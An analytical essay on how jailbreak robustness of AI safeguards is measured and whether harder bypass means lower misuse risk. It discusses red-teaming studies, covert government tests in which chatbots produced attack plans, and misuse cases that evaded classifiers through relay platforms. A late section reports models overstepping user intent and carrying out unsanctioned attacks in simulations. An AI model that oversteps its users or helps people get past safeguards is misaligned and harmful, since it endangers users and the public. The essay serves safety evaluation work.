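Differences in grading can distort comparisons between studies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that apparent progress from one study to the next can depend substantially on the grader. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which tests attacks that unfold over several messages, reports that success rates can drop substantially when three graders must agree that an attack succeeded. The largest drops were for attacks whose developers had used lenient graders.

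Using one grader throughout isn't always enough, because it may make different mistakes on different models. If *a* is the true success rate, *T* is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *F* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be

*T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed 50% of the time. The grader classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, it detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. A new model that refuses in an unfamiliar style, or gives long partial answers, could therefore look safer or less safe than its predecessor only because the grader makes different errors on its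 replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the grader's error rates for each model. FAR.AI did so for its leaderboard. Its graders missed 24.7% of real successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. These rates are similar, so missed successes probably don't explain much of the gap between Google's and SpaceXAI's models.

The test requests can also be flawed. One set of 160 supposedly harmful questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If a developer trained its model to stop refusing such questions, the model would score worse on that test, but few people would consider it more dangerous.

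### Attacks age and attackers improve

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, ran 13 published attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The attacks' average success rate was 61% for the two models from 2023, 44% for the four from 2024 and 36% for the four from 2025. However, models from the same year can differ by more than the yearly averages do. Among the 2025 models, the average was 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 from 2023. The yearly averages therefore depend on which models are tested, and they would not have changed over time if every year's sample had contained two models like Claude and two like Qwen3.

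The choice of attack matters just as much. One attack worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while another's success rate fell only from 83% to 79.5%.

Xu and colleagues credit the gains in the strongest models to extensive red-teaming, layered defences and training the models to reason about safety. The gains could also come from developers training their models on the test questions, but Xu and colleagues checked for this and concluded that exposure to the questions can't explain all of the improvement.

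Developers could also have trained against the attacks. If they had only learned to block old attacks, those from 2023 should have weakened more than those from 2024. But between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the survey's average for the five attacks from 2023 fell by about half, from 64% to 31%, while the average for the seven from 2024 fell by more than two thirds, from 55% to 17%. Twelve attacks are too few to settle the question, though, and Anthropic could have trained against both groups before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

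The exact wording of an attack probably stops working sooner than the idea behind it. FAR.AI rewrites the attacks it finds online because it expects developers to have patched the most widely shared prompts. A tester who keeps reusing such prompts word for word would see success rates fall steadily, even if a small rewrite would make the attack work again.

Attackers such as AISI's team and OpenAI's outside testers get better with practice. If the time experts needed to get past safeguards stayed at six hours for two years, that could therefore mean the safeguards had kept up with much stronger attackers.

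Testing with fixed attacks usually makes defences look better than they are, sometimes by a very large margin. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Risk Under Pressure* that attacks tailored to 12 published defences generally succeeded over 90% of the time, though the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Fixed tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly in Cisco's single-message test but best of all in its multi-turn test. Cisco sells security products and profits when customers worry about AI models, so its overall rates need some caution, but that motive doesn't explain why the two tests rank models differently. If a developer improved only its models' resistance to single-message attacks, the single-message test would show a clear trend and the multi-turn test might show none.

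### Separating better defence from changed attacks

To tell whether the defence or the attack has changed, a tester needs to run both old and new attacks on an old model and a new one. The success rates below are invented.

| | 2025 attacks | 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 60% | 90% |
| 2026 model | 10% | 60% |

Most testers attack each model once, using the attacks they have at the time. They would see a 60% success rate in both 2025 and 2026 and conclude that nothing had changed. A tester who reran the 2025 attacks in 2026 would see their success rate fall from 60% to 10% and report a sixfold improvement.

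The full table supports neither conclusion. The 2026 attacks succeed against the old model 90% of the time and against the new one 60% of the time, so the defence has improved by 30 percentage points against these attacks. It improved by 50 points against the older attacks, and the extra 20 may come from training against attacks the developer already knew. The attackers have improved too, raising their success rate against the old model from 60% to 90%.

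The test would need many trials. With 100 independent attempts in each cell, the 30-point gain would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The 20-point difference between the gains would have a 95% interval from about 4 to 36 points, which barely excludes zero. A hundred rewordings of one attack would count as fewer than 100 independent attempts.

The new attacks also have to be fair to both models. If a team develops them on the new model and keeps those that work, the new model will look weaker than it is. The team could instead develop the attacks on a third model, or spend equal time on both. Ideally its members wouldn't know which model they were attacking, since people who expect the new one to be tougher may try harder or give up sooner. Several teams should repeat the test, with half starting on the old model, because what a team learns from the first model will help it attack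 the second.

Gray Swan's published results come close to this design. Researchers ran the saved attacks from the 2025 competition on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those from the 2026 competition on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Running the 2025 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro would complete the table. This extra run would cost little, though comparisons between the 2025 and 2026 attacks would be rough because the two competitions used different scenarios.

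For other models, it may be impossible to fill in the older half of the table. Outsiders can't test a model that its developer has withdrawn. Even if the model is still available, the developer may have retrained its classifiers since the first test, so a retest would measure the old model with new safeguards.

Tests of the same named model may also have used different versions. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI released a new version of Sol in August but kept its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work on the July version. Developers could solve most of these problems by keeping a dated copy of each model, with its original safeguards, for approved testers.

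### Proposals for common measurement

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report results in a comparable form. They would use shared benchmarks and report results for each category of biological risk, along with how often safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report how easily testers got past the safeguards and how well the model performed afterwards. Developers would do this for each major way they offer the model, since one model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

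These recommendations would fix several of the problems in the six cases. Readers could see when a model scored as safer because it refused more requests, and whether a jailbroken model was still useful. But developers can train models to do well on any shared benchmark, so the standard would need a regular supply of new attacks or unpublished questions. GovAI also acknowledges that current tests mostly examine the model's own safeguards and leave out much of the protection from access controls and monitoring.

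GovAI sketches how to combine the results into overall "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A single level would be easy for a regulator to use, but setting it would require judging, for instance, how far account monitoring makes up for weak refusal training. There is almost no evidence for making that judgment.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has started with the smaller problem of classifying attacks. In February 2026 it published a system that sorts single-message jailbreaks by how they manipulate a model, with each attack in exactly one category. MLCommons stresses that the classification isn't a benchmark. It wants testers to generate attacks with documented code so that others can reproduce them years later, to run each request with and without the attack, and to check the grader's accuracy separately for each category.

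If two testers used these categories, readers could see whether their attacks overlapped. A gain in one category and a loss in another would no longer cancel out in an average. But the categories cover only standalone messages, and Cisco's results show that these may reveal little about longer conversations. The categories also can't standardise the skill of a person who invents an attack outside them.

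Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring how much computation an attacker needs, an idea borrowed from cryptography, where people rate a code by the work needed to break it. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with eight billion parameters needs about five trillion operations to process 300 tokens. The researchers add up the operations for the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the grader. They then plot the attack's success rate against this total to find the number of operations at which the attack succeeds half the time.

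Measuring the computation an attack needs puts very different attacks on one scale, but it doesn't produce one trend. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. The training made attacks from ready-made templates slightly harder, raising the computation needed from 21 to 25 trillion operations. But it made attacks that used the model's internal gradients much easier. These never reached a 50% success rate on the original model within the ten steps allowed, whereas they reached it on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations.

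Measuring attacks by computation can also give a misleading impression of progress. The gradient attacks needed 20 times as much computation on a model with seven billion parameters as on one with half a billion. But the larger model is about 15 times the size, so each step takes roughly 15 times as much computation. The number of steps therefore rose by only about a third.

Extending the method to commercial systems would be difficult. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested models with up to eight billion parameters and used three kinds of attack, none of which adapted to a particular defence. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their size, so outsiders would have to guess how much computation each reply takes. Measuring computation also leaves out the hours an expert spends thinking, which AISI's results suggest matter most against the best-defended systems. The method seems most useful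 for comparing automated attacks on open-weight models.

### Results that nobody publishes

Better measurement wouldn't help with tests and jailbreaks that are never made public. Criminals who find a working jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret, which makes safeguards look stronger than they are. Academic publishing probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are, because researchers rarely write papers about attacks that failed.

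Testers and developers also withhold details for good reasons. FAR.AI gives its full report only to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. OpenAI says the safeguards section of its GPT-5.6 card summarises an internal report that contains information useful to attackers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the counts and examples these organisations choose to release.

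Choosing which pair of systems to chart can create an apparent trend where none exists. Suppose a tester times one expert on each of 20 pairs of equally strong systems, with an older and a newer system in each pair. If search times vary as much as the exponential assumption implies, there is a 39% chance that at least one newer system will appear more than 40 times as hard to break as the older one. A tester who published only the most extreme pair could then report a large improvement when there was none. AISI hasn't said how many pairs it could have chosen from when it charted Models A and B, so readers can't correct for this selection.

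Medical researchers reduce selective reporting by registering trials before they start. Safeguard testers could do the same by recording in advance the model, date, level of access, number of attempts and threshold for success, then reporting the result even if they found nothing.

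## Whether harder bypass means less risk

Suppose testers solved these measurement problems and showed that universal jailbreaks now take 40 times as long to find on every leading closed model. It would be natural to conclude that AI had become safer, but that follows only if four other things are true:

1. Attackers who face the extra work give up, or the developer catches them.
2. Those who give up don't get the same help from another model.
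3. Those who get through obtain nothing more dangerous than before.
4. The model doesn't become riskier in ways that have nothing to do with malicious users.

### How effort and harm can rise together

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 1,000 people want a chatbot's help building a weapon. Jailbreaking the old model takes ten minutes, and its help adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's chance of carrying out an attack. Jailbreaking the new model takes seven hours, but the new model is more capable, so its help adds 1 percentage point.

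How many people persist depends on their patience. If patience follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* hours, the share who keep trying for at least *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*m*). With *u* as the added chance of success, the expected number of extra attacks per year is

1,000 × e^(−*t*/*m*) × *u*

| Average patience | People who persist, old model | People who persist, new model | Extra attacks, old model | Extra attacks, new model |
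|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 846 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 3 hours | 946 | 97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 10 hours | 983 | 497 | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| 100 hours | 998 | 932 | 1.0 | 9.3 |

The new model is 42 times as hard to jailbreak in every row, but the change in the number of attacks depends on how long people try before giving up. Attacks fall 93-fold if people give up after an hour on average, stay the same at about three hours, and rise ninefold at 100 hours.

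Someone prepared to spend months on a weapon probably wouldn't give up after three hours. But the seven hours in AISI's test was an expert's time, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Suppose a novice needs 350 hours to jailbreak the new model but can still copy a public attack on the old one in ten minutes. Even if people were willing to spend 100 hours on average, only about 30 of the 1,000 would persist long enough to succeed, and extra attacks would fall from 1.0 to 0.3 a year. A publicly posted jailbreak would remove most of that benefit until the developer fixed it.

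The attackers who keep trying to bypass safeguards are also unlikely to be typical. If more patient attackers tend to have more skill and money, safeguards mostly turn away the people who were least likely to succeed, and harm falls proportionally less than the number of attackers.

### Giving up and getting caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some of the best public evidence about how real attackers respond to safeguards. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases.

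In one of these, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help with vaccines, but the applicants had ties to a military research institute and had described themselves as civilians. They were reaching Claude through another company's platform, which got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the platform's operator later regained access with new identities. The operator kept trying even though the classifier and the bans had both worked as intended.

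Anthropic found that another group, a cell in northern Yemen, persisted through many refusals while using Claude to develop software for a guided rocket and plan longer-range missiles. The Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* quotes the company as saying that its safeguards blocked many of the requests, "but not all of them". Anthropic had no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. The refusals may have slowed the project, but it is hard to tell by how much without knowing how the group would have done with no refusals, or with no chatbot.

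These cases show that determined attackers exist, but not what share of attackers are determined. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and it can report only what it detected. Attackers who gave up after one refusal would be very hard to distinguish from curious users. If next year's edition describes twice as many cases, misuse may have doubled, or Anthropic may have got better at finding it.

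Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, the copying of a model's abilities into another model. Fable 5's stricter classifiers may have kept attackers out, but the model was also available for only about two of the nine months, because it came out in June and was then suspended for most of that month. Attackers therefore had much less time to misuse it, and Anthropic had less time to notice.

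### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak that gets a model to answer may also make the answer worse, since the attack often disguises the request or buries it in other instructions. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax. A high tax would offer some protection even after the safeguards failed.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers tested each model on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, with and without the jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, much as a careful attacker could do by practising on public questions.

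When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points), and still did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. The main reason stronger models lose less seems to be that they are better at working out what a disguised question means.

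An attacker who can choose among jailbreaks will care more about the best one than about the average. The automated attack that got most harmful biology questions past Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues found no trade-off for this attack between evading the classifiers and preserving the quality of the answers.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long, practical tasks than on multiple-choice questions. Across the five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. But OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol caused almost no loss on long hacking tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers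 not count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable. That is sensible advice, and their employer had no obvious reason to exaggerate how useful its jailbroken models are.

Models have also become more capable without being jailbroken. In mid-2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first saw a model outperform human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. By December 2025, every frontier model it tested did so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

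This growth changes how much the older safeguard results matter. myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were far from being able to help with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards mainly had to stop novices from reproducing known weapons. Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance about its current models, so it has restricted a much wider range of biology questions. Three of the four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protected those two older models. A safeguard of the same strength around a current model would leave more risk, because each failure could do more damage.

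### Switching to another model

Someone refused by one model can try another. In the chikungunya case, the intermediary platform automatically sent requests that Claude rejected to models with looser safeguards, so switching took its users no effort.

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to remove, because users can strip out the safeguards and developers can neither ban those users nor repair downloaded copies. When a developer replaces a closed model, customers lose access to the old version, but an open-weight model with a known weakness stays available as long as anyone keeps the file.

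Open-weight models used to be much less capable than closed ones, which limited the harm they could do. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, said they trailed closed models by four to eight months. If that still held in 2026, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed model in June would be available to download between October and the following February. The gap is an average over general tests, so open-weight models could trail by more or less in any particular skill.

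How much substitution weakens a safeguard depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose a closed model's safeguards turn away 90% of attackers. If half of those people switch to an open-weight model that gives them 60% as much help, the safeguards prevent 63% of the harm:

0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.63

If everyone who would misuse a closed model switches to an open-weight model that is just as good for their purpose, the closed model's safeguards prevent none of the misuse, no matter how long they take to jailbreak.

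Weaker alternatives do seem to make a difference in practice. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher off its more capable models, and that the company estimates the weaker ones gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Although this is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, the case is a real example of safeguards helping by pushing someone towards a worse tool.

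Developers of open-weight models could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbreak would expose less harmful knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but thought it unclear how targeted and effective the technique would be in practice. The results of AISI's October 2026 test on protein models were encouraging on both points, though a user might be able to restore the missing abilities with further training.

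Filtering seems more promising for specialised knowledge than for general skills. A developer can remove papers about a particular pathogen, but probably can't remove what a model needs to break into software without also removing what it needs to write and repair software. A user could also supply some of the missing documents in a prompt. And a filtered model helps only if other developers don't release an equally capable one trained on unfiltered data.

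### Buying time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that safeguards can't keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so more developers can build one, and it becomes harder to ensure that they all safeguard it. AISI argues for strong safeguards because they delay cheap and widespread misuse. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of an ability (or anticipating it) and malicious people being able to use it in practice. During that time, governments can pass rules, and defenders can use the same ability to prepare.

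The value of a delay depends on how quickly society can adapt. Suppose an ability would cause the same amount of harm every month until defences are ready, and perfect safeguards prevent all of that harm for six months, until an unprotected model has the same ability. The safeguards prevent half of the total harm if the defences take a year to build, but only a tenth if they take five years.

The argument is therefore probably stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Defenders can use a capable model to find flaws in their software and may be able to repair many of them within months. Building laboratories and stockpiling vaccines take longer. But developers usually find it easier to guard against biological misuse, so safeguards may cause the longest delays in the field where a few months help least.

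The buffer also depends on more than one company. If a rival's closed model is nearly as capable as Claude and much easier to jailbreak, the added protection from better safeguards on Claude alone lasts only until that model catches up. FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini suggest that this was a problem in July 2026, at least outside biology.

Some delay is still valuable, and AISI is right that a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can always break it. But governments have to act within that delay, since six extra months achieve very little if nobody uses them.

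### What the GAO got from four chatbots

Expert red-teamers mostly try to beat the strongest defences. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in a way that was closer to ordinary use. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO chose the four using a survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a bomb scenario and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid.

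The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They first tried prompts from published work by researchers and standards bodies, but all of these prompts failed. They then improvised, using what the GAO calls common ways around safeguards. Brinsa explains that they planned to stop when a chatbot gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. All four chatbots gave such information in under 12 hours.

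The GAO then checked the information more thoroughly than most red teams do. Its staff consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials in shops and visited suggested locations. They judged the plans largely viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out, though an attack would not necessarily succeed. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the plans contained errors, such as misplacing roads and overlooking high walls.

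All four tests succeeded, but four is a small sample. If the tests were independent attempts with the same chance of success, that chance would be at least 47%, with 95% confidence. The GAO says it ran too few trials for statistical significance.

More importantly, nobody attempted the same plans without a chatbot. The GAO acknowledges that the details weren't new and that many were already online, but says the chatbots completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected that the tests couldn't measure uplift, the extra help a person gets from AI, without a baseline. This objection is fair. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring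 any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. Its investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so a real novice with the same answers might have done worse.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies from the tests and found that three fell short of its policies. That is a failure rate of less than 1% per reply, but the investigators still got what they needed. The three bad replies may have been enough, or much of the useful information may have come from replies that OpenAI considers acceptable. The second possibility would be more worrying, because making prohibited answers harder to get wouldn't stop someone who can use permitted ones instead.

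All four companies say their products have improved since the tests. OpenAI also replayed the requests with GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had led to the three bad replies. This is encouraging, but the replay used a fixed list of old requests, whereas the GAO's investigators had changed their requests when they were refused.

The GAO's results don't contradict AISI's seven-hour result, which was for biological misuse, while the GAO asked about explosives and the electrical grid.

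In a larger test with similar results, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-olds on ten popular chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that, across more than 700 replies, eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violence, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every exchange. Any resulting harm would again depend on how useful the help was, but the time an expert needs to break the best biology safeguards is barely relevant to chatbots like these.

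### When the user isn't the problem

Misuse safeguards protect against people who want a model to do harm, but a model can also do harm its user doesn't want, for instance by deleting files nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI strengthened its misuse safeguards for GPT-5.6. It also reported that the model went beyond what its users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

Even a rare failure can cause many incidents, because it can happen to any user. Suppose a model carries out ten million tasks a day and oversteps in one of every 100,000. That makes 100 incidents a day, or 200 if the rate doubles. Most would presumably be minor, while a single successful weapons attack could be catastrophic, so counting incidents isn't enough to compare the two risks. But a system's total risk can still rise if worsening conduct by the model adds more risk than better resistance to misuse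 removes.

Some safeguards help with both problems. A monitor that blocks hacking could stop both a criminal and a model that starts hacking without being asked. Refusal training is less likely to help with the second problem, because the model has no harmful request to refuse. Developers therefore have to measure the two separately. Astra, for instance, held up well against private red teams but carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than its predecessors.

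Safeguards can also increase risk by hindering defenders, as Astra's standard safeguards do by blocking most proof-of-concept exploits. If safeguards stop more repairs than attacks, they could make software less secure overall. OpenAI's separate access for verified defenders is meant to prevent this, but its effectiveness depends on how many maintainers of important software can get it.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

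A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and similar systems. Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example shows how an AI developer could write one for the risk of misuse.

Their hypothetical developer first has a red team measure how much effort it takes to get harmful requests answered. It puts the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how many people the extra effort would dissuade and how much harm the rest could do with the AI's help. The developer compares this with the harm expected if its AI didn't exist, and checks whether the added risk is below a limit it has set. It keeps updating the estimate after release. If someone posts a jailbreak that takes minutes to copy, the measured effort drops, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to repair the safeguards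 or restrict the AI before much harm can occur.

This is the same kind of calculation as the invented example with 1,000 attackers, but with more realistic inputs, few of which exist yet.

| Input | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time to jailbreak the model | Red-team tests with several experts | Mostly single times for a few systems |
| Novice's time | The same tests with novices | AISI's expectation that it is far longer |
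| Help from a jailbroken model | Trials on safe laboratory or hacking tasks | Trials with working models, and benchmarks for jailbroken ones |
| Help available elsewhere | Repeated tests of rival and open-weight models | A general gap of four to eight months |
| Time to notice and repair a jailbreak | Developers' own records | About two weeks to repair Fable 5 after the government's order |
| Number of attackers and their patience | No direct method | Cases that developers or police detect |

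With enough money and effort, a developer could fill in most of the table. But it can't survey would-be terrorists about how long they would keep trying, so it would have to base the last row on past cases and expert opinion. That guess matters a great deal, since changing only the average patience in the invented example turned a 93-fold fall in attacks into a ninefold rise.

Every decision to release a model involves guesses about attackers, and a safety case states those guesses so that others can challenge them. If a developer publishes only the final estimate, however, it can look more certain than it is, and someone could reasonably consider it worse than no number. The developer could instead publish results for a range of assumptions, along with the point at which the conclusion changes. A regulator could then reject a case that holds only if most attackers give up within three hours,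 without knowing exactly how long attackers persist.

The estimate also has to cover every way of reaching the model and every harm that matters. A case built only on biology tests in the main app would leave out cyberattacks through the business interface. Since the case concerns misuse, the developer would need a separate argument about what the model might do on its own.

### The international panel's judgement

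The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that many safeguards are improving but remain fallible. More than 100 experts helped write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It came out in February, before most of that year's major tests.

Those tests strongly support the second half of the judgement, since AISI kept breaking OpenAI's cyber safeguards and the GAO got past the safeguards of all four chatbots. They also support the first half for the best-defended systems, especially in biology. The word "many" is harder to check, because testers have repeatedly studied the safeguards of only a few developers, and SpaceXAI seems to have improved in biology but not much elsewhere.

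The panel was right not to claim that misuse risk has fallen, since a claim about harm requires much more evidence than a claim about safeguards. But its wording is too broad to guide a decision about any one model, because a safeguard is fallible whether a novice can beat it in ten minutes or specialists need weeks. A government deciding whether to allow a release would need to know how hard the model's safeguards are to bypass and how much damage the model could do once someone bypassed them.
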